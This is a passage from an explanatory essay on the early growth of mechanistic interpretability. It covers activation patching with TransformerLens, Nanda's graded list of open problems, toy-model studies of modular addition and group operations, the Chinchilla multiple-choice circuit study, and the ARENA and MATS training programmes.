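model.run_with_hooks("Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex",
                     fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_resid_post", swap)])
```

The first line runs the "Carroll" text and saves its activations. The function replaces the vector at position 5, the surname's position, with the saved one. The last command runs the "Hart" text with this replacement after layer 6. The model now ranks "Carroll" above "Hart", which drops to 1,920th place among the possible next tokens. Since the two texts differ only in the surname, the saved vector must carry the information about the surname.

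Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information travels. In GPT-2 Small, information about the surname stays at its own position until around layer 10, when most of it moves to the final word. The model copies information about the first name, "Alex", to the position of "Hart" around layer 4, then to the end of the text around layers 5 and 6. After layer 7, replacing the first name's information at the earlier positions makes no difference, because the model has already identified which word to copy.

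This resembles the induction mechanism, but in GPT-2 Small it is spread over several layers. StefanHex therefore moved to a two-layer model that can barely do the task, and patched its heads one at a time. One head in the first layer wrote information about "Alex" at the position of "Hart", and one in the second layer copied "Hart" to the end. Their attention patterns fitted the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues had described. Another first-layer head, which detects repeated words, probably supports a second version of the mechanism, though StefanHex had not yet confirmed this. The role of another second-layer head remained unclear.

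The exercise was a good one because the result was already known, so a learner could compare the answer with a published circuit. It also introduced some of the method's pitfalls. The two surnames must have the same number of tokens, or the positions no longer line up. Measuring "Hart" against "Carroll" is also somewhat arbitrary, since a swap can ruin the prediction without making "Carroll" more likely, as swapping the first name does.

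Nanda built TransformerLens around a single implementation that could run many slightly different models, so users could apply an analysis written for one model to another by changing the model's name. This made the code harder to read, so he wrote a separate, simpler version of GPT-2 for people to study. The developer of *graphpatch*, a rival library, thought the design was hard to maintain because somebody had to convert each new model before anyone could use it. An early demonstration notebook for TransformerLens lists just over 40 models, and version 3 supports more than 9,000. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain the library.

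TransformerLens did not satisfy everyone. In *nice-hooks*, BorisTheBrave (2023) described leaving an interpretability hackathon halfway through that spring and coming away appreciating "how bad the tooling is in this area". BorisTheBrave then wrote another free library for working with hooks. Still, within a few years TransformerLens had a gallery of research that used it, from individual users' notebooks to conference papers.

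### The 200 problems

The problem series consists of eleven posts: the getting-started guide, an introduction and one post for each of nine categories. In each category post, Nanda explained why the area interested him, gave practical tips and resources, and listed problems, with stars on those he found exciting. He graded every problem for difficulty:

- A: a good beginner problem, which should take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
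- B: approachable for beginners, but a substantial project of at least several weeks.
- C: harder or vaguer, comparable to an internship of two or three months.
- D: ambitious, and only a rough idea that the researcher would first have to turn into a project.

Nanda called the grades rough guesses, especially the time estimates. Volunteers list the problems and their grades in a table on the website Coda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has 339 rows, partly because it splits some questions into several parts.

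| Category | Rows | Grade A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | Do MLP layers correct mistakes like "keep … in bay"? |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | How does a model continue "Monday, Tuesday"? |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | How does a small model sort a list? |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 6 | What happens when some features are much rarer than others? |
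| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Why does a model learn five-digit addition one digit at a time? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | When does removing a head give misleading results? |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Can one write curve detectors by hand, including colour? |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | How does a small agent play Pong? |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 | Which neurons separate a bat that flies from a cricket bat? |

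64 rows have grade A, 169 have B, 91 have C and 15 have D. By Nanda's grading, fewer than a fifth of the problems were easy places to start, and half were projects of several weeks or more. Nearly 40% of the grade A problems were in the last category, which largely consists of looking for neurons with recognisable meanings and testing guesses about them. There were none for image models, where the Distill group had begun, or for reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Someone who followed the grades would almost certainly have started with language models or small algorithmic tasks.

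Nanda advised readers to find a section that excited them and then a problem within it, without worrying about whether it was the best one. He suggested trying five favourites for a day or two each and keeping the most promising. He told beginners to stick to problems graded A or B and to choose one that seemed really easy, because they would badly misjudge what was easy. If it did turn out to be easy, they could move on to something harder.

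Nanda also wrote for two kinds of discouraged reader. Some believed they had to master a long list of skills before attempting any research. Others expected research to be easy and concluded after their first setback that they had no talent for it. He told both groups that getting stuck is normal and that a failed project is still a success if the researcher has learned something. Research skill, he wrote, is "especially hard to gain without mentorship", and he could mentor only a few people himself. He suggested contacting PhD students and joining the field's Discord servers.

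Nanda chose problems on which he expected newcomers to make progress, and warned that he had left out important directions that were harder to state concretely. Such a list is good for training but a poor guide to what a field most needs to find out. If many newcomers follow it, the field will learn more about whatever is easy to test in a small model.

### From a listed question to a result

Problem 5.22, grade B, is to try to reproduce the sudden appearance of induction heads in models whose intermediate training snapshots are available through TransformerLens. A researcher can apply Olsson and colleagues' two measures, one for induction heads and one for in-context learning, to each snapshot and check whether both change sharply at the same stage of training. According to the table, code that works on the two-layer attention-only model should work on all the others.

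Connor Kissane made a notebook that answers at least part of the listed question. The maintainers of TransformerLens include it in their gallery as a partial replication of the induction-heads paper. The gallery has nothing on how the project began, so Kissane may not have taken the idea from the list. Even without a new discovery, a replication like this is a useful check on the original result.

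A hackathon participant got closer to a new result on problem 2.2, which asks how models continue familiar sequences such as numbers or days of the week. According to the participant's note in the Coda table, several of these tasks shared components, including attention head 9.1, which produced the next item in the sequence. The participant called the work "rushed and crude" and hoped to continue it. Someone claimed the same problem again in April 2024.

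The list suited hackathons because many of its problems needed neither a large computer nor new software. Nanda wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a hackathon that Apart Research organised, condensing his advice into what participants could use in a weekend. He advised them to watch an hour-long introduction to transformers, skim the TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into a free notebook and pick a problem. He thought they should be able to make progress on any problem graded A and perhaps some graded B. For people who wanted to do little coding, he recommended Neuroscope, where they could read the texts that activate a neuron, guess what it detects, and type in new texts to test the guess.

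Everyone else could copy code from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. It replicates part of Redwood's analysis of sentences about "Mary" and "John", so a participant could substitute other sentences and get a first result quickly. This convenience carries some risk, because borrowed code will produce a plot whether or not the method suits the new question. Nanda warned of a related problem, that researchers studying toy models of superposition can easily find something striking that has no relevance to real models.

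### How many problems did people solve?

Jay Bailey made a spreadsheet of the problems so that readers could find collaborators and avoid duplicating each other's work. The Coda table has the same purpose, with columns for existing work, work in progress and requests for help. Contributors leave their entries as comments, and the maintainer adds them to the table.

The clearest early figure for how many of the problems had been worked on comes from the text of a small play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). On 20 July 2023, about seven months after the series began, 12 problems were listed as having existing work, which is 6% of the 200 in the title, or under 4% of the table's 339 rows.

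In March 2026 the table also had 12 rows with a written note or a claim, though not the same 12. Some of the notes record only that somebody intended to work on a problem, while a finished piece of work may appear as a bare link. The dated entries run from April 2023 to April 2024. One person made five of them, all on toy models of superposition. This contributor finished a post on problem 4.1, about whether dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, makes features line up with individual neurons, and claimed four more problems over the following three weeks.

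Few people used the table, and its last dated claim came 16 months after the series began. But the table is a poor measure of the work itself, because a project appears only if somebody reports it. Kissane's notebook has no written claim beside problem 5.22. Problem 8.8, which suggests applying circuit methods to decision transformers (models that choose actions in games and similar settings), has no written claim either, although Joseph Bloom did this and his project is in the TransformerLens gallery. Problem 3.20 concerns Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello, and Nanda himself published a study of it.

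Nanda's own instructions would also keep the count low. A reader following them might try five problems for a day or two each and abandon four, as Nanda intended, but would probably learn something from each. BorisTheBrave's library came out of a hackathon and solved no listed problem. But some of the work that matches the list would have happened without the list. A better measure would be how many people started with the list and were still doing research a year later, but neither the spreadsheet nor the Coda table tracks that.

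There is some indirect evidence. On the forum LessWrong, the introduction to Nanda's series has a vote score of 108, while the nine category posts score between 13 and 40. The general invitation seems to have attracted more interest than the problems themselves. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2024 that lists such as Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field". They were in a good position to judge, but they gave no numbers. Bloom's career fits their view, since he later appears with Nanda in the recommended citation for TransformerLens and helped write a major review of the field in 2025. But one career does not show how much the list helped the average reader, and Bloom may not have needed it.

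### The lists that followed

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a notice to his list of open problems saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. His main reason was that it did not cover sparse autoencoders, which he now considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to write a second version one day. The version 3 documentation of TransformerLens still directs beginners to the original.

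The Apollo researchers published their own list for the same reason. It grew out of internal planning, after the team had finished several projects and thought of more new ones than it could take on. The team released the extra ideas, grouped them by topic, and listed who had proposed each one so that readers knew whom to contact.

Much of the Apollo list concerns sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the input, so it can help trace how one feature leads to another. Some ideas are technical refinements, such as better ways to train these tools, and others are much more ambitious. Lee Sharkey proposed finishing what the Distill group had started by training sparse autoencoders on AlexNet, an early and influential image model with only eight layers, and labelling every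 feature and every connection between features.

Another Apollo proposal was to measure how much researchers understand about a very small language model. They would write ordinary Python code for every word pattern, induction head and other rule they could find in the weights, then compare the program's predictions with the model's. Any gap in performance would show how much the explanation leaves out. The Distill group had done something similar by hand for curve detectors, but this test would apply to a whole model.

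The Apollo researchers hoped outsiders would take up these projects, and some of the smaller ones might suit an able beginner. But readers needed to know a lot about sparse autoencoders to understand many of the descriptions, let alone choose between them, so the list seems better suited to people who had already finished a project or two. Nanda's grade A problems, by contrast, had included training a model to find the larger of two numbers.

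The next list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), was for experts. It shares its title with the Coda table, but it reviews the field and the problems that the field might benefit from prioritising. It has 29 authors, from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as Harvard and MIT, and non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI. They include Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had helped trace the "Mary" and "John" circuit at the start of his career.

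Sharkey and colleagues divide the open problems into improving the methods, applying them to particular goals, and dealing with the field's social and technical challenges. Problems on this scale could occupy whole research groups for years. A funder or the head of a research team could use the review to decide what to support, but a student with a free weekend would still need somebody to find a manageable question within one of its topics. Because 29 people from competing institutions wrote it, the review carries more authority as a statement of priorities than one person's favourites, but a list they could all agree on is likely to be broad.

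Nanda continued to write for beginners after he joined Google DeepMind, where, according to his *About Me* page, he now runs the mechanistic interpretability team. In his updated guide of September 2025, he advises them to spend at most a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, reviewing after each one what they did and what went wrong. They can then take on larger projects, still working in stretches of one or two weeks. The required techniques now include sparse autoencoders alongside activation patching, and he recommends using a language model as a tutor.

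Nanda's advice on choosing a problem has changed less. He still tells beginners not to look for the best project. If they lack the judgement to find a good question, he advises them to extend a published paper in a small way or ask a mentor for a question. He now calls finding a mentor a major priority, and in the guide he invites readers who want a career in the field to apply to his MATS stream.

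## Why first projects used small models, and what they could show

In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda wrote one post on toy language models and another on algorithmic tasks. A toy language model is a transformer trained like a large one, but with only a layer or two. Nanda trained twelve such models, with one to four layers, and put them in TransformerLens so a beginner could load one by name and start work.

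The most obvious reason to start small is that small models take less computing power and engineering work. The model in the best-known project of this kind has one layer and, going by its published dimensions, about 226,000 parameters. The researchers published a Colab notebook that reproduces their results. GPT-2 Small has roughly 500 times as many parameters, and Chinchilla, the largest model discussed below, has about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. For the Chinchilla project, Google DeepMind staff had to redesign their research code extensively, and colleagues had to accommodate changes to the company's language-model software.

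Researchers also have a better chance of fully explaining a small model, because it has less room for complicated processing between its input and output, both of which people can read. In a one-layer model, each neuron adds directly to the logits and no other component uses its output, so a researcher can see the neuron's effect on every possible next word. In a twelve-layer model, up to eleven later layers may alter that effect.

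Nanda also hoped that mechanisms found in small models would recur in large ones. His main example was the induction head, which had also helped explain how GPT-2 Small handles "Mary" and "John". He was less sure of his other argument, that studying toy models teaches researchers how to reverse-engineer networks. The residual stream and the division of attention heads into QK and OV circuits had proved useful well beyond toy models, but some techniques had carried over less well.

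One drawback of toy language models is that a beginner may not know what to study. One reader told Nanda that they had loaded a one-layer model and felt lost, because they did not know what it could do and so had nothing to measure. Nanda suggested looking through the texts that most activated the model's neurons until a consistent pattern appeared. Algorithmic tasks avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the task, trains a model on it from scratch and knows the right answer to every question.

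### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a transformer that had learned only one task, addition modulo 113. Totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Nanda did most of the work as an independent researcher, after Tom Lieberum built a minimal version of the model and noticed regular waves in its activations.

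The method the network learned is easier to follow on a clock face, where addition is modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, so adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock means turning 300° from 12 and then another 90°. The total of 390° is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1 o'clock.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. For 10 o'clock these are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 o'clock they are 0 and 1. If x is the first angle and y the second, two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

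cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock.

The network still has to choose among the possible answers. It gives each candidate a score, using the candidate's own angle z:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. In the example, 1 o'clock gets 1, 2 o'clock gets 0.87 and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, gets −1.

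The lead over 2 o'clock is small, and with 113 numbers around the circle the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network widens the lead by running several clocks at different speeds and adding up their scores. Suppose a second clock moves 150° for each hour instead of 30°. The right answer scores 1 on this clock too, for a total of 2, but its neighbours score −0.87, which brings their total to 0. The best wrong answers are now 3 and 11 o'clock, with 1 each. The trained network used five clocks, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places out of 113 at each step. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

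The embedding supplies the cosines and sines, the attention heads and the MLP layer multiply them, and the final weights compute the scores. The multiplication is difficult because neurons add their inputs. Attention makes it easier, because a head multiplies the information it copies by attention shares that also depend on the input.

### How the researchers tested the explanation

Nanda and his co-authors began with the waves that Lieberum had noticed. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only six of 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible in the embedding. Later parts of the model made significant use of five of them.

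They then looked for the trigonometry in the weights. The matrix that connects the 512 neurons to the 113 logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix by size. Along the ten matching directions, the neurons' activations closely followed cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits over every possible input.

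A formula can fit a network's activations well without describing what the network relies on, so the researchers also altered the model. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other did no harm. When they kept only the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the parts their account left out were mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

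The explanation is less complete for individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 largely followed a formula in a single frequency, and replacing all of them with their formulas did not affect accuracy. The researchers left the other 79 as they were. This is still a much fuller account than Wang and his colleagues had for the "Mary" and "John" circuit, which did not really pass its completeness test.

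### Why test accuracy jumped

The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and they had proposed several explanations for it since its discovery in 2022.

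Because Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm the finished model used, they could look for signs of it in earlier versions. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it measures how well the trigonometric method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, which roughly measures how well the model can do from memory. The two measures divided the training into three phases:

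1. Memorisation, up to pass 1,400. The model learns the training pairs by heart, and the five frequencies play no part.
2. Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the model gradually moves from memory to trigonometry. Its ordinary loss stays flat on both the training and the test pairs.
3. Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000. The model loses what it had memorised, and test accuracy jumps.

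The change seems to come from weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. The trigonometric method works with smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar technique, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay. So the jump came at the end of a long, gradual change. The networks had already learned the general method by then, but the memorised answers had probably been interfering with it on new pairs.

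Barez and colleagues place the study alongside induction heads and the GPT-2 Small circuit in their short history of the field. It attracted attention because large models also seem to gain some abilities abruptly, and people would like to predict when this will happen. But the two measures could not have been used for prediction, because a researcher can calculate them only after learning from the finished model which frequencies matter. Nanda and his co-authors had no way to predict when the jump would come. They also acknowledged that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures applied to one task.

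### Do networks learn the same algorithm each time?

If every network learned its own way to add, explaining one network would help little in understanding the next. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied whether networks learn the same methods, using a larger family of tasks. Bilal Chughtai led the project while taking part in SERI MATS.

The tasks come from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in sequence.

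Angles alone cannot describe shuffles, so the researchers generalised the clock method to matrices. For any finite group, mathematicians can write each operation as a matrix, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. They call this a representation of the group. For the clock, the matrices are rotations, and each speed of the hand corresponds to a different representation. The simplest useful representation for shuffles has two values, 1 for a shuffle with an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Two odd shuffles combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. This only narrows 120 possible answers down to 60, so the network needs another representation to find the right answer. In the model the researchers studied most closely, this second representation used four-by-four matrices.

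Chughtai and his co-authors trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, from four random starting points each. All of the networks fitted the same general algorithm, which converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with each candidate answer. However, networks with the same design and training data learned different representations, depending only on their random starting weights, and varied in how many they learned and in what order. The researchers had expected the networks to learn the simplest representations, but this was only a loose tendency.

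Chughtai and colleagues saw this as evidence for weak universality, the idea that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, the idea that they share specific features and circuits. If so, a beginner who explained one small network could expect the same type of algorithm to appear in other networks, but details such as the five frequencies would probably be specific to one training run. The researchers still hoped for something like a periodic table of features that networks draw on. They also thought that if universality proved false, the field should put more effort into automated methods that work directly on the models people care about.

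A team at MIT soon found a larger difference. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally. The standard transformer used the method that Nanda and his co-authors had found, which the team called the Clock. The other also placed the numbers on a circle, but then used a new method, which the team called the Pizza.

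The Pizza method places the two numbers on a clock face and starts from the point halfway between them. On a clock, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all make 1, and their halfway points lie on one straight line through the centre, in the direction of an hour hand at half past twelve. Every other total has its own line. So the network only needs to find which line the halfway point is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Neurons can do this with absolute values, without multiplying the inputs together.

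The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their halfway points are all at the centre, where the lines cross. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause much the same problem. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was always right with all six circles, but right only 32.8% of the time when the researchers removed all but one.

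The two methods also predict different scores for a candidate answer:

Clock: cos(x + y − z)

Pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides. For each of the three main circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various strengths between fixed and normal. Most of those that placed the numbers on circles used the Pizza when attention strength was below a fairly sharp threshold and the Clock when it was above. The threshold was higher for wider networks. But by a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers used circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the figures don't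 measure how often an ordinary transformer would depart from the Clock.

The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on a circle and end with the same cosine, so one could still see them as versions of the general algorithm that Chughtai and his co-authors described. They differ in how the network gets from the two inputs to the angle of the sum. The general description leaves out this difference, so it doesn't show which inputs the Pizza network handles poorly. The networks without circles are harder to reconcile with a single algorithm, and Zhong and his co-authors left most of the work on them for later.

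### From small models to Chinchilla

Lieberum, who had noticed the waves in the addition model, later led a study of a much larger model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Nanda was again a co-author.

Researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter A, B, C or D. They could not have studied this in a small model, because a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It did a little better when they scored it on the text of the answers instead. The largest version chose the right letter 68% of the time.

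The tools from small models also worked on Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. On multiple-choice questions, 45 of these components accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. The researchers checked this with activation patching, copying the activations of the 45 components from one question into the model's run on another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

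The researchers called the most interesting group of components correct-letter heads. Earlier heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it into the prediction. Experience with induction heads would have suggested instead that the model first copies each letter to the text of its answer, then finds the right text and reads off the letter. The attention patterns ruled this out, because the heads attended to the letters themselves.

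The researchers had more difficulty establishing what information the heads used. They reduced each head's matching process to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these dimensions represented a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute. The heads apparently use something like list position, along with information specific to the usual four letters.

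Lieberum and colleagues called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had much less effect when the researchers patched them individually, and nobody had a satisfying explanation. The study also concentrated on the last part of the circuit and left out how Chinchilla determines the answer. The methods scaled much better than the quality of the explanation did. Deleting everything that the explanation of the addition model didn't cover improved the results, while a change of labels was enough to expose a large gap in the explanation of Chinchilla.

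Earlier that year, AXRP had asked Nanda whether findings from small models would hold at larger scales, and he called it an empirical question without much data yet. The main evidence was that induction heads had been found in models of different sizes, but GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any model in which the Anthropic group had found them. More evidence has accumulated since. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and other researchers have traced circuits in large language models. This is progress in applying the methods directly to large models, but it doesn't show that circuits from small models recur there. Barez and colleagues still list scalability and generalisability among the field's open problems. Their survey also uses induction heads as worked examples in its chapters on features,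 circuits and training, and these heads are probably still the clearest case of a mechanism that carried over from toy models.

### Did researchers choose small models because they were easy?

The objection is partly right, and Nanda accepted it as fair. Researchers ultimately want to understand large models, and success on a toy model helps only if something carries over. The criticism applies especially to the addition study, because its model had a single task with a neat mathematical solution, whereas a language model has to do thousands of different things with the same neurons. Researchers also continued to select favorable cases at larger scales. The Chinchilla team used only six subjects, on which the model did especially well, and expected little superposition in the task.

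Nanda replied that the lessons from toy models probably generalised well enough to justify a good deal of work, as long as researchers carefully tested whether they did. If the lessons did not generalise, he expected to learn something important about transformers from that. This was his guess, and the Chinchilla results are better evidence that the tools generalise than that the explanations do.

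A better reason to use small models is that other people can check the results. The Pizza paper, which appeared five months after the addition study, used a large number of trained networks to find out when each method appeared. Small models are therefore useful for learning what counts as evidence, even if a particular finding doesn't apply to larger models. Repeating this work with hundreds of Chinchillas would be too expensive for anyone, and Lieberum and his co-authors had to leave open whether other large models choose answer letters in the same way.

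## How MATS and ARENA trained newcomers, and what their trainees produced

By 2023, a beginner could learn to use TransformerLens, choose a problem from a list and test an idea on a small model, all for free. Advice from an experienced researcher was much harder to get, and two programmes, ARENA and MATS, offered it. ARENA is a coding course with free online exercises, and it also runs in person for about 30 people at a time. MATS, which started in late 2021 as SERI MATS, pairs new researchers with experienced ones for several months. Both programmes cover AI safety in general, so their trainee totals include many people who never worked on interpretability.

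### How ARENA teaches interpretability

McDougall founded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which ran its second course for six weeks in London in the summer of 2023. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on the course, had based its curriculum on Redwood's MLAB, on Jacob Hilton's deep-learning syllabus and on feedback from the first course. Much of the interpretability material came from Nanda's free tutorials. Transformers and interpretability took up eight of the 24 taught days, more than any other subject. The rest covered reinforcement learning, neural network basics and the engineering of large training runs.

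McDougall writes exercises by replicating papers, as he explains in *How ARENA course material gets made*. He looks for existing code to start from, preferably a self-contained notebook with visible output. He then reproduces the result himself and turns his functions into exercises. He thinks this works because a student who has to write a function is in much the same position as he was. He used this method for exercises on the "Mary" and "John" circuit, which he first heard about in a talk at the second MLAB course.

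An early exercise asks students to find induction heads. They give a small model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. At position 60, the current token has already occurred at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11, where the token that followed it stands. That is 49 places back, and the distance is the same everywhere in the second half. The student writes a function that gives each head a score:

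score = average of A(i, i − 49) for i from 51 to 100

Here A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. An induction head scores close to 1, and most other heads score close to 0. This test is a simplified version of the one the Anthropic group applied to its 34 models. Students then look for the same mechanism in the weights, so they check a published claim in two ways within a day or two.

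The interpretability part now takes a week. According to ARENA, its May and June 2026 course still covered induction heads, the GPT-2 Small circuit, superposition and sparse autoencoders. It also added exercises on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and on attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the model's output.

Far more people have used the exercises than have attended the course. By late 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall had counted over 2,800 unique visitors to the website and over 300 members of a Slack group for people studying remotely. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end of that summer's in-person course. Of the 15 people then training in Nanda's MATS stream, six rated the ARENA exercises among the three resources that had helped them most. Organisers of other courses also asked to use them. It is hard to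 tell from these figures how many people learned anything, because a visitor may have read one page and left. In 2026 ARENA moved the exercises to a new website and said it planned to add user accounts and progress trackers, which might show how many readers finish.

### Who attended ARENA in person, and where they went

ARENA's in-person course stayed about the same size while demand grew. The fifth course had 28 participants and the sixth, in September and October 2025, had 27. The seventh, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants from about 370 applications. The eighth drew 571 applications, and the organisers selected 35 people, though the report on that course also gives the number of offers as 30. Eight of the 35 could not come, 27 started and 26 finished.

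Few of these people were beginners. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and it selects applicants with a coding test and an interview. Someone who could not program would have to start with the free material.

Participants felt they had learned a lot. In the eighth course, their average rating of their own competence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 out of 10, and their confidence in finding a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9. But several found the pace too fast, and some reported getting only about halfway through the week's exercises. After the 2023 course, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures of learning that did not depend on participants' own reports, but three years later ARENA still relied mainly on surveys from the first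 and last days.

Participants in ARENA's sixth course estimated that they would have needed 3.5 weeks to learn the interpretability material alone. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh course and 2.4 in the eighth. ARENA does not explain the drop, but better language-model tutors may be part of the reason. One participant thought the course had not taught the material much faster than self-study would have, but had provided the structure and motivation to do it at all, which may be the most important thing a classroom adds to free exercises.

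At the end of ARENA's eighth course, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which came about because they were at ARENA. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one was going into a neighbouring field. After the seventh course, ARENA listed no confirmed jobs. Four participants were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course, and nearly all the others were applying or intended to.

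A survey on the last day of a course comes too early to show how it affected anyone's career. ARENA says that earlier participants went on to MATS and similar programmes, and to engineering jobs at Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but it gives no numbers. One example is Can Rager, who graduated in physics and moved into language-model interpretability through ARENA and the part-time programme AI Safety Camp. According to MATS's profile *Can Rager*, he then joined the summer 2024 MATS cohort, where he and his collaborators started SAE Bench, a set of tests for comparing interpretability techniques.

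### How MATS matches people with mentors

MATS selects its mentors first and lets them choose the participants for their groups, called streams. In the winter of 2023–24, 429 people applied and 63 got places. Mentors set their own application tasks. David Dalrymple, a mentor who worked on mathematical theory, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and why they preferred it, while Nanda asked for about ten hours of research. Mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants.

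MATS lets mentors choose, as the Distill editors recommended when they closed their journal. It added practical support that a volunteer journal could not afford, including an office, housing, a stipend and research managers. The managers help participants plan their work and notice problems the mentor might miss. MATS now pays participants $1,250 a week and provides $2,000 a week for computing.

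Mentors' time is the scarce resource. In a survey of mentors that winter, 95% said that one more participant would have taken time from their own projects. MATS therefore grew mainly by finding more mentors. It had about 90 participants and 40 mentors in the summer of 2024, and 87 participants and over 50 mentors in the winter of 2025–26 (MATS, 2026). The latest cohort began in Berkeley and London on 28 September 2026, according to MATS.

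### An applicant's way through Nanda's stream

Nanda runs his own admissions process, which starts with a research task. In August 2025 he asked applicants to choose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, spend about 12 hours on it (20 at most) and send him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and reading done beforehand did not count toward the limit. He recommended using language models, though he would reject write-ups that read like careless machine output. He wanted a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and the best applications would teach him something new.

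About 32 applicants would then enter a paid five-week online phase. For the first three weeks they would study part-time, attend talks and try working with one another on projects lasting a few days, and for the last two they would work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda intended to choose about eight people for the next phase, largely based on their sprints.

Connor Kissane is one of the few people whose path from a beginner's exercise to mentored research can be traced. He had made the notebook replicating part of the induction-heads paper before he entered Nanda's stream in the winter of 2023–24. In his sprint, he and Robert Krzyzanowski trained sparse autoencoders on the output of attention layers, when most such work concerned MLP layers or the residual stream. They found many recognisable features in a two-layer model, including some that represented a particular word as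 the next one in a repeated sequence.

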